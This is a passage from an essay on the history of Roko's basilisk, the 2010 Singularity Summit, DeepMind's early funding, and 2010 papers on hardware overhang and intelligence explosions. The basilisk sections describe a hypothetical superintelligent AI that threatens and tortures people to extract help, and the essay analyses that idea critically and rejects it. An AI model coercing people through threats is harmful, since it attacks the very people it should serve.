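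Roko offered the argument as an objection to building such an AI. Rob Bensinger, who worked for the institute, stressed this in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), and the original comments support this. A reader called Gerard said that threats of torture would send a mob to storm the institute rather than bring in donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks" and wanted to replace CEV with a goal that couldn't involve threats against people who reduce risk.

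The post also suggested that donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give away any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor would win and keep the donor's side of the bargain. When someone asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he said "sure".

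### Why the threat fails

Suppose that carrying out the punishments would lower the AI's utility by c, and that fear of them brought it extra help worth b before it existed. By the time the AI can punish anyone, it has either received that help or not, so punishing would lower its utility by c without changing the past. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore never punish anyone, and anyone who understood the AI would know that.

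A TDT-like AI compares whole policies. Punishing is worth b − c and not punishing is worth zero, so punishing is better only if b is larger than c. For example, say 100 people understand the threat, and the AI gains 20 units from each person who gives in and loses 1 unit for each person it punishes. If 10 people give in and the AI punishes the other 90, b is 200 and c is 90, so the policy is worth 110. If everyone ignores the threat, b is zero and the policy is worth −100. If Gerard was right about the mob, b is negative and the AI does even worse.

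So the AI has a motive only if enough people would give in. An AI that could predict each person perfectly would have no reason to threaten the 90, because they won't pay. It would threaten only the 10, who will pay, so it would never need to punish anybody. Roko had noticed part of this himself, writing that donors who gave more for fear of punishment would make the AI more likely to want to punish them.

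The illustration favors Roko's argument by assuming that people can predict what the AI will do. Copies of a program can cooperate because they share their code, but nobody in 2010 had the code of a superintelligent AI. Readers could only guess how one would behave, and an AI would gain nothing by matching their guesses. Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

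The AI also has a reason to bluff, since it does best if people believe the threat and comply, and it then uses no resources on torture. Yudkowsky compared this to defecting against a trusting partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might find a way to rule out cheating, but a blackmail victim has no reason to help the blackmailer prove it is serious.

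Another objection concerns the AI's values. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian". But CEV doesn't require an AI to maximise total welfare regardless of the harm, and few people would want donors tortured for giving too little. Yudkowsky later put the probability that a Friendly AI would do this at about zero. He added that he would build a different AI if he expected a design to do it.

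That last objection doesn't apply to an AI with bad values, but such an AI might have any goal. It might punish people for helping to build it, or for giving in to its rivals. Yudkowsky made this point in the original thread, saying you could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy. Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God in case he punishes unbelievers, has the same flaw, since a different god might punish believers. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports that Roko accepted the comparison in 2020.

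Nobody has proved that TDT-like agents can resist blackmail in general, or that they would give in. In 2010 Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an agent should accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail, but he said a proof would have to wait for a better version of TDT. The difficulty is that an agent that can keep promises even when doing so hurts it can also carry out threats that hurt it. If you commit to refusing and the blackmailer commits to punishing you anyway, you both lose, and the theory doesn't settle who should back down. Yudkowsky had left open this question of who "acts first" in 2009.

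He has since suggested a partial answer, using a game in which two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. If you think $5 each is fair and the other player insists on $6, you agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they would do better to ask for $5, however firmly they have committed to demanding $6. But this depends on a shared idea of what is fair, and both players get nothing about one time in six when one of them insists on $6.

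### The deletion

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments and told him, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because such thinking was "the only possible thing" that gave them a motive to carry out the threat. He said he was banning the post so that it wouldn't give people nightmares or give "distant superintelligences" a reason to blackmail anyone foolish enough to think about them that closely. He then removed the post and the whole discussion.

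He gave a simpler reason in the notice that replaced them, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that this would justify removing it even if its ideas were false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to stop discussing the topic and said he would ban any comments on it.

Roko deleted everything he had written on LessWrong and left. He returned briefly some months later and wrote that he wished he had never come across the link that first got him thinking about the singularity. He still took the idea seriously, putting the probability of the harm he had exposed himself to at about 1 in 500.

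Some users were furious. One argued that if a tiny chance of making AI more dangerous could justify deleting a post, it could justify almost anything, and that nobody could say whether the deletion had raised or lowered that chance. Another threatened to make a catastrophe slightly more likely every time a moderator deleted a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers to improve the odds of a harmful regulation. Other users took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky didn't give way.

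The dispute was about how to handle an information hazard, which is true or seemingly true information that can cause harm if people learn or spread it. Yudkowsky's rule was not to publish an idea that might hurt the people who learn it and can't help anyone, however unlikely the harm. The rule is sensible, though limited, and Roko had broken it by his own judgment, since he posted the idea believing it might be dangerous.

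But the rule is about publishing, and Yudkowsky had to decide how to handle a post people had already read. His angry comment made everyone think the post contained something frightening, and the ban made them curious. The moderators also deleted the replies, many of which explained why the argument fails, so people who were already worried lost the best help available. Bensinger thought that if somebody might be able to repair the argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and if nobody could, there was no point in keeping the ban.

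One commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that people only hear about censorship when it fails. Reddit's moderators remove comments without telling the people who wrote them, and on one large forum they blocked every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. This is a good reason not to conclude that deletion never works. But Yudkowsky's deletion drew attention, and he came to agree that it had been "a huge mistake". Asking Roko privately to take the post down would probably have worked, because Roko had come to believe that spreading the idea was risky.

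### What Yudkowsky feared

Critics have usually taken the deletion as proof that Yudkowsky believed the argument, and his 2010 comment gives that reading considerable support. He said that coming up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" takes real cleverness, and that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". The word "hopefully" in the deletion notice also suggests that he wasn't sure the idea was wrong.

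On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said he had been shocked that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had promptly posted it on the public internet. It had not occurred to him "for a fraction of a second" that Roko might be right about CEV. But he worried that some variant of the idea might get around the obvious objections, so he deleted the post as a precaution. He said he had foolishly failed to make clear that he was yelling about the whole class of ideas.

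The 2010 comment supports Yudkowsky on the main point, since he never wrote in it that a Friendly AI would punish anyone. He suggested that a Friendly AI should cancel out the effects of blackmail by other superintelligences, so that they would have no motive to try it. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to imagine a blackmailer in detail would know enough to be at risk, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

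His later account plays down how alarmed he was. In 2010 he treated Roko's post as a possible danger in itself, not just as something close to dangerous ideas. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he opened a thread for uncensored discussion on Reddit two and a half years after the deletion, but kept telling people that their arguments were flawed without explaining why. In 2014 he said he was still holding back some of the objections he knew, in case the ones he had given turned out to be flawed. The critics are therefore right that he thought the subject might be dangerous, although he is also right that he never accepted Roko's conclusion.

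### How the story spread

Because of the ban, outsiders told the story first. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a mocking account to RationalWiki's page on LessWrong and wrote that "they really do believe that". LessWrong users who were worried about the basilisk but couldn't discuss it on the site began emailing RationalWiki's editors for help. The editors responded with a separate article that included a long section reassuring frightened readers, which LessWrong had failed to provide. The article became the main public source on the affair.

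Bensinger complained that RationalWiki mistakenly described the basilisk as an argument for giving money to AI research, although nobody had ever cited a case of someone using it that way. He found the same claim in *Business Insider* and elsewhere. Roko had argued that if the institute built its AI, the AI would torture people, and that the institute should therefore build something else. Without the second half of that argument, his criticism of the institute looks like a way to extort money for it.

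In July 2014 *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that thinking about such bargains makes them more likely if you have committed yourself to TDT, and that at least some LessWrong members had done so. He gave no evidence of how many. Later that year the webcomic *xkcd* ran a strip about the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which someone acting as an AI tries to talk a guard into letting it out. The strip's hover text mentioned the basilisk.

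LessWrong's users discussed the comic in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014), and many of them were frustrated with how Yudkowsky had handled the matter. He had just posted a long attack on Reddit against RationalWiki, which the comic hadn't mentioned, and moderators removed it until he edited it. One user advised him to sound amused rather than outraged. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for the institute. Others wanted an official page they could send people to, and in October 2015 LessWrong published one and ended the ban.

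By then the basilisk had spread beyond its original audience. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video that year, and in 2018 the same pun brought her and Elon Musk together. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, treats the story as a case of implicit religion, meaning commitments outside organised religion that take a religious form. The basilisk resembles a god who judges people and sends the ungenerous to hell, which probably explains much of the story's appeal.

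In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, the central figure of the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This reverses Roko's threat, which was aimed at people who did too little to save the world. Her account shows that a variant of the basilisk could frighten someone even if no variant works, but it doesn't establish how much the idea contributed to what the group later did.

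Critics still use the episode against Yudkowsky's work on other subjects. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls the basilisk an "unhinged" belief from Yudkowsky's website and also cites the ban. But a post on a community blog isn't its founder's belief, and the book's case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone doesn't depend on acausal blackmail.

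### How many people were frightened

Roko reported that one person at the institute had been worried enough to have "terrible nightmares". In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky mentioned harm to "at least some readers", and he may have had the same person in mind. Roko was plainly distressed, and so were the people who emailed RationalWiki, though its editors never said how many.

The story grew as people repeated it. By 2021, Wikipedia's article claimed that Yudkowsky had said the idea gave readers nervous breakdowns. None of the sources cited for the claim said this, and it seems to have come from a newspaper's report of a rumour about a single reader.

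The best figures on this anxiety come from a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong. Of the 1,606 who answered a question about it, 142 (8.8%) said the basilisk had made them anxious at some point, and another 189 (11.8%) said it had, but only because they worried about everything. Asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, most people said an hour or less, or that they hadn't worried at all. Only 93 of 1,518 (6%) chose a day or longer, including 25 who chose a week or longer and four who chose years.

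Fewer people believed the argument than the press coverage suggested. Of 1,469 survey respondents, 75 (5%) said it was correct, and eight of those had also said that they didn't know what it was. Another 339 said it was correct but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. Some critics suspected that the institute was profiting from the fear, but the 75 gave about 5% of all the donations that respondents reported, roughly in proportion to their number.

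Volunteers filled in this survey six years after the post, when the basilisk was already a running joke, and some of them may not have answered seriously. People who had left the community for good because of the idea were unlikely to take part. Brief unease was fairly common among respondents. Lasting fear of this nonexistent threat was rare, but a few dozen people had worried about it for days or weeks.

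## The San Francisco Summit and the Munich papers

Three weeks after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, the institute held its annual Singularity Summit at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010. "The singularity" loosely means the point at which intelligence greater than ours changes the world beyond recognition. An intelligence explosion among AI systems is one way to get there, but the 2010 Summit was mostly about another, improving human brains.

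### The Summit

In the institute's press release, posted on LessWrong as *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), Vassar called intelligence enhancement "the other route to the Singularity". People with enhanced minds could invent better enhancements, much as AI could design better AI. The speakers included Joe Tsien, who had engineered mice and rats to learn better, Allan Snyder, who used magnetic stimulation of the brain to enhance narrow skills, and Irene Pepperberg, who studied intelligence in grey parrots. The best-known speakers were the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the magician and sceptic James Randi.

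Some of the forecasts were bold. According to the press release, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski believed we were ten years away from being able to upload ourselves into computers. Those ten years ended in 2020, and nobody has uploaded a person. Kurzweil told the audience a full simulation of the human brain was two decades away.

The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* had an amused but fairly respectful tone. Vassar told the reporter that either robots will kill you and everyone you love or "you are going to live forever", and that very clever people could make a strong case for each. Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, showed pictures of mating worms and squid before describing a "planetary superorganism". Steve Mann, billed as the world's first cyborg, played "House of the Rising Sun" on jets of water. Goertzel said he would be among the least shocked people if the singularity came in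 2015, and wouldn't be amazed if it took until 2100.

### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old London neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer, gave the talk that mattered most in the long run. According to the journalist Hal Hodson in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis argued that the mind was too subtle for its rules to be written down by hand, as some researchers had tried to do. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to working out how Microsoft Excel works by examining a computer's transistors. He wanted to study the methods the brain uses to process information and use them in software. His main example was sleep, when the brain replays experiences and draws general principles from them.

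His company, DeepMind, later trained programs by trial and error, having them replay their own experience many times. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. This fits the talk well, although the large language models that came later owe much less to neuroscience.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, spoke on how to measure intelligence. He and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all computable environments, with simple ones counting for more. Its score is the sum of 2^(−K) × V over those environments, where V is the reward it can expect in an environment and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts about 1,000 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody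 can compute the exact score, because there is no general method for finding K, but the definition applies to any machine, whether or not it resembles a person.

Hodson reports that Hassabis also came because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded the Summit, and that he had spent a year trying to get an invitation. His opening slide carried the DeepMind logo. This was the company's first public appearance, three months before its official founding in November.

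*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. At a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, Hassabis noticed a chessboard and used the conversation opener he had prepared. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to hear a pitch from all three DeepMind founders the next day. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

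The party was probably the Summit's opening reception, though Metz and colleagues don't say so. The Independent's reporter attended that reception in a home borrowed from Thiel, in the same part of the city. Either way, the institute's co-founder made the introduction, and its conference gave Hassabis a reason to be in town. He might have found the money elsewhere, though few investors in 2010 wanted to fund AGI research. Thiel's investment was about nine times what he had given the institute over the previous year.

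Hassabis did not share the institute's sense of urgency at the time. He told The Independent that AI was "so far away from anything being dangerous" that researchers needed to do much more work before they could properly analyse the dangers. He also correctly predicted "amazing breakthroughs by 2020". By June 2026, in remarks published by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he was predicting that people would look back in ten years and realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity".

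### Hardware overhang

Several of the institute's researchers had papers at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Munich from 4 to 6 October. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, organised a track there on the singularity. Shulman posted Eden's call for papers on LessWrong and wrote that good papers could help to legitimise the field and so reduce existential risk, while poor ones could do the reverse. He offered to discuss drafts and said the institute might pay for travel. Only three weeks after the conference, Goertzel complained that nobody had written down the institute's argument.

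Shulman, who worked for the institute, wrote his own paper with Anders Sandberg of Oxford University. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from a popular forecast that cheap computers will exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that programmers will probably produce human-level AI within two decades after that, and so before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing what program to run on it.

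Shulman and Sandberg thought the critics were partly right. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the talk, Sandberg (2010) wrote that better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often helped more. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights that can't be hurried, because 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

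But this doesn't make AI safer. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly the largest computer its builders can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, and any intelligence explosion will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, there will already be more computing power than one human-level AI needs, which is called a hardware overhang.

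If the computing power you can buy for a given sum doubles every two years, and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware is ready, there will have been ten doublings, and money that would have run one AI will run 1,024. If the work splits up well, you could instead run one AI about 1,000 times faster, and it would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Someone who is pessimistic about software should therefore expect human-level AI to come later but more abruptly. Sandberg thought this was the more dangerous case, because society would be unprepared and developers would have strong incentives to compromise on safety to be first.

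He also thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity. That seems too strong. A late singularity would be abrupt only if the last pieces of software arrived more or less together. If software improves in small steps, programs somewhat worse than people will come first and use up much of the spare hardware, and the world will have some time to adjust.

Progress since then has looked more like small steps, as software has improved and developers have put the available hardware to use. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, while the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

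Even an early, hardware-limited AI could still arrive with an overhang, for a reason that Sandberg's account leaves out. Today's systems learn from enormous amounts of data, and training one takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose a company trains a language model for 100 days on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), or about 1.2 million tokens a second. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running, so the same computers could afterwards produce about 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for some 350,000 copies that each write ten tokens a second. The real number depends on memory and other details, but a developer with barely enough hardware to train a human-level AI will be able to run a great many copies of it.

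### Is intelligence simple?

How suddenly the software arrives depends partly on how complicated it has to be. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask whether efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles, as in physics, or needs many special tricks. Salamon and Rayhawk were on the institute's staff, and János Kramár was a visiting fellow from Harvard.

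They quote the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who guessed that building a machine as capable as a person could take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and that the breakthroughs would have to come before the big project. On the other side, they cite the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared the mind to a Swiss army knife. Tooby had joined Legg, Goertzel and Yudkowsky on a Summit panel about narrow and general intelligence, according to the list of recordings in *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010).

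Part of their evidence is mathematical. Given unlimited data and infinite computing power, a program of fewer than 100 lines can learn to predict any data source as well as any other computable predictor. This doesn't show that a practical version, with limited computing power, would be simple. Another result is that no learning method beats the others across all possible worlds. A method can do better only in worlds that suit it, so general intelligence is possible only if the real world has regularities that turn up almost everywhere.

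The rest of the evidence comes from biology and history. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which would be surprising if intelligence were a collection of special tricks. Enlarging a brain would then help little, just as no simple edit to the first half of a phone book would produce the numbers in the second half. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it isn't very hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. The history of AI gives mixed evidence, and so does human culture, where the scientific method made whole societies more capable but so did potato farming and Arabic numerals.

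Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence "weakly" favours simple principles, and call it extremely preliminary. I think they were right about learning. Developers have built systems that write, program and answer questions in almost any field by training one general kind of network on more data with more computing power. This resembles their example of evolution making an animal smarter by adding the same kind of brain tissue.

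They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected simple principles to lead to a conceptual breakthrough with little warning, and possibly to designs transparent enough for people to show that they were safe. In fact the principles needed huge amounts of hardware, which gave the world years of warning, and they produced networks that nobody fully understands. A simple learning method can produce a very complicated system, which weakens the institute's hopes of a provably Friendly AI.

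### Faster minds and more of them

Kaj Sotala, a visiting fellow, asks in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010) what advantages an AI would have over people. An AI might think faster, rewrite itself to remove its biases, copy itself, and buy or steal more computers. Its copies could share information so closely that they should be compared to a perfectly coordinated society rather than to one genius. People would also find an AI hard to predict, because we understand other minds by assuming that they resemble ours.

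His most striking claim is that we might suddenly have AI that thinks 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds. In his scenario, researchers first build a computer large enough to simulate a brain in biological detail, which he says would take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second. They study the simulation and find a far more efficient program that does the same thinking. He says the brain itself performs only about 10^11 operations a second, so the efficient program would run on that computer much faster than a brain thinks.

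The arithmetic is correct. Twenty-five years is about 790 million seconds, so fitting them into eight seconds means thinking 100 million (10^8) times faster than a person. A computer that performs 10^19 operations a second, near the bottom of his range, is 10^8 times faster than a brain that performs 10^11.

Sotala takes his figure for the brain from the roboticist Hans Moravec, but *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives one 1,000 times higher. Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions a second and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the brain. With that number the speed-up is 100,000, and 25 years of thought takes about 2.2 hours rather than eight seconds. This is still far beyond any human, so Sotala's argument still holds. Both times also assume that the work divides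 neatly among many processors, a limitation Sotala discusses.

Copying has turned out to be a more immediate advantage than speed. Companies routinely run very many copies of one model, while a single copy writes perhaps tens of times faster than a person. Sotala was also right to leave open whether the first AIs would be free of human biases, since models trained on human writing have picked up many of them.

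Steven Kaas and Peter Salamon, with Rayhawk and Anna Salamon from the institute's staff, worked out what copying could do to the economy in *Economic Implications of Software Minds* (2010). In a standard growth model, output depends on capital and workers. Investing in more machines helps less and less, because there are only so many people to use them. Kaas and his co-authors changed the model so that capital can also make more minds. Then investment adds workers along with the machines, and the usual slowdown disappears. If the new minds also improve technology, growth keeps speeding up. In its simplest form:

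dK/dt = aK²

K is the amount of capital, dK/dt is how fast it grows, and a is a constant. One K is there because more capital, with the minds it pays for, produces more output to invest. The other is there because more minds produce better technology. If capital starts out growing at 5% a year, it doubles in 10 years, then in 5, then in 2.5, and so on. These times add up to 20 years, at which point K becomes infinite.

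Without the second K, the equation would give ordinary exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it, such as an energy shortage or an essential task that machines can't do. Companies can already turn money into more running copies of an AI, but those copies can't yet do some jobs, including much of the physical work of building more computers.

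### Can software alone set off an explosion?

An AI could avoid the slow work of building computers by improving its own software. *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, is about this possibility, in which AI systems become dramatically more capable on existing hardware. Forethought studies the transition to advanced AI.

In the model used in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, progress accelerates only if a number called r is above 1. This number is roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles.

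If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of researchers you can run. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much work as the last. With twice as many researchers, it takes 0.71 times as long, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long, so progress slows down. The value of r is smaller when improvements get harder to find or when researchers duplicate one another's work, which was Sandberg's point about the 10,000 people. Forethought's researchers also assume that returns get worse as software nears its physical limits, so even an explosion would end.

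The philosopher David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, argues that believers in the singularity have not justified their assumptions about growth. Bostrom had cited the steady doubling of computer hardware as a sign that constant effort brings exponential progress. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, because the industry kept putting more research into each doubling. He is right, and this defeats Bostrom's version of the argument, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. With r at 2, each doubling also takes more work than the last, but progress still accelerates because the number of researchers grows even faster.

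Computing power may be a more serious obstacle, since AI researchers need it to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a formula that economists use for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. If L is research labour, K is computing power and Y is research output, one version is:

Y = (0.5 × L^(−0.2) + 0.5 × K^(−0.2))^(−5)

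If all three start at 1 and K is held fixed, a thousand times as much labour raises output only about tenfold, and infinite labour raises it 32-fold. That limit is high, since at 32 times today's pace a year of progress would take 11 days. It would be much lower if output depended more strongly on experiments.

Hardware can improve too. In 2026 Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled software and hardware research together, so that progress in one could speed up the other. Software progress that would slow down on its own might then keep accelerating, though more gradually, because people or robots still have to make the chips.

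The value of r can't be determined from the record so far, because developers have hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time, and nobody has cleanly separated how much each contributed to the gain in software. If most of the gain came from bigger experiments, extra AI researchers will add less than the simple model implies.

In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026), leaders of the field say that machines are beginning to accelerate their own development. Thorstad's objections give no reason to doubt this. But even if r were below 1, AI would speed up research at first, and the gains would then fade. In an explosion, each doubling would take less time than the one before, even without more hardware.
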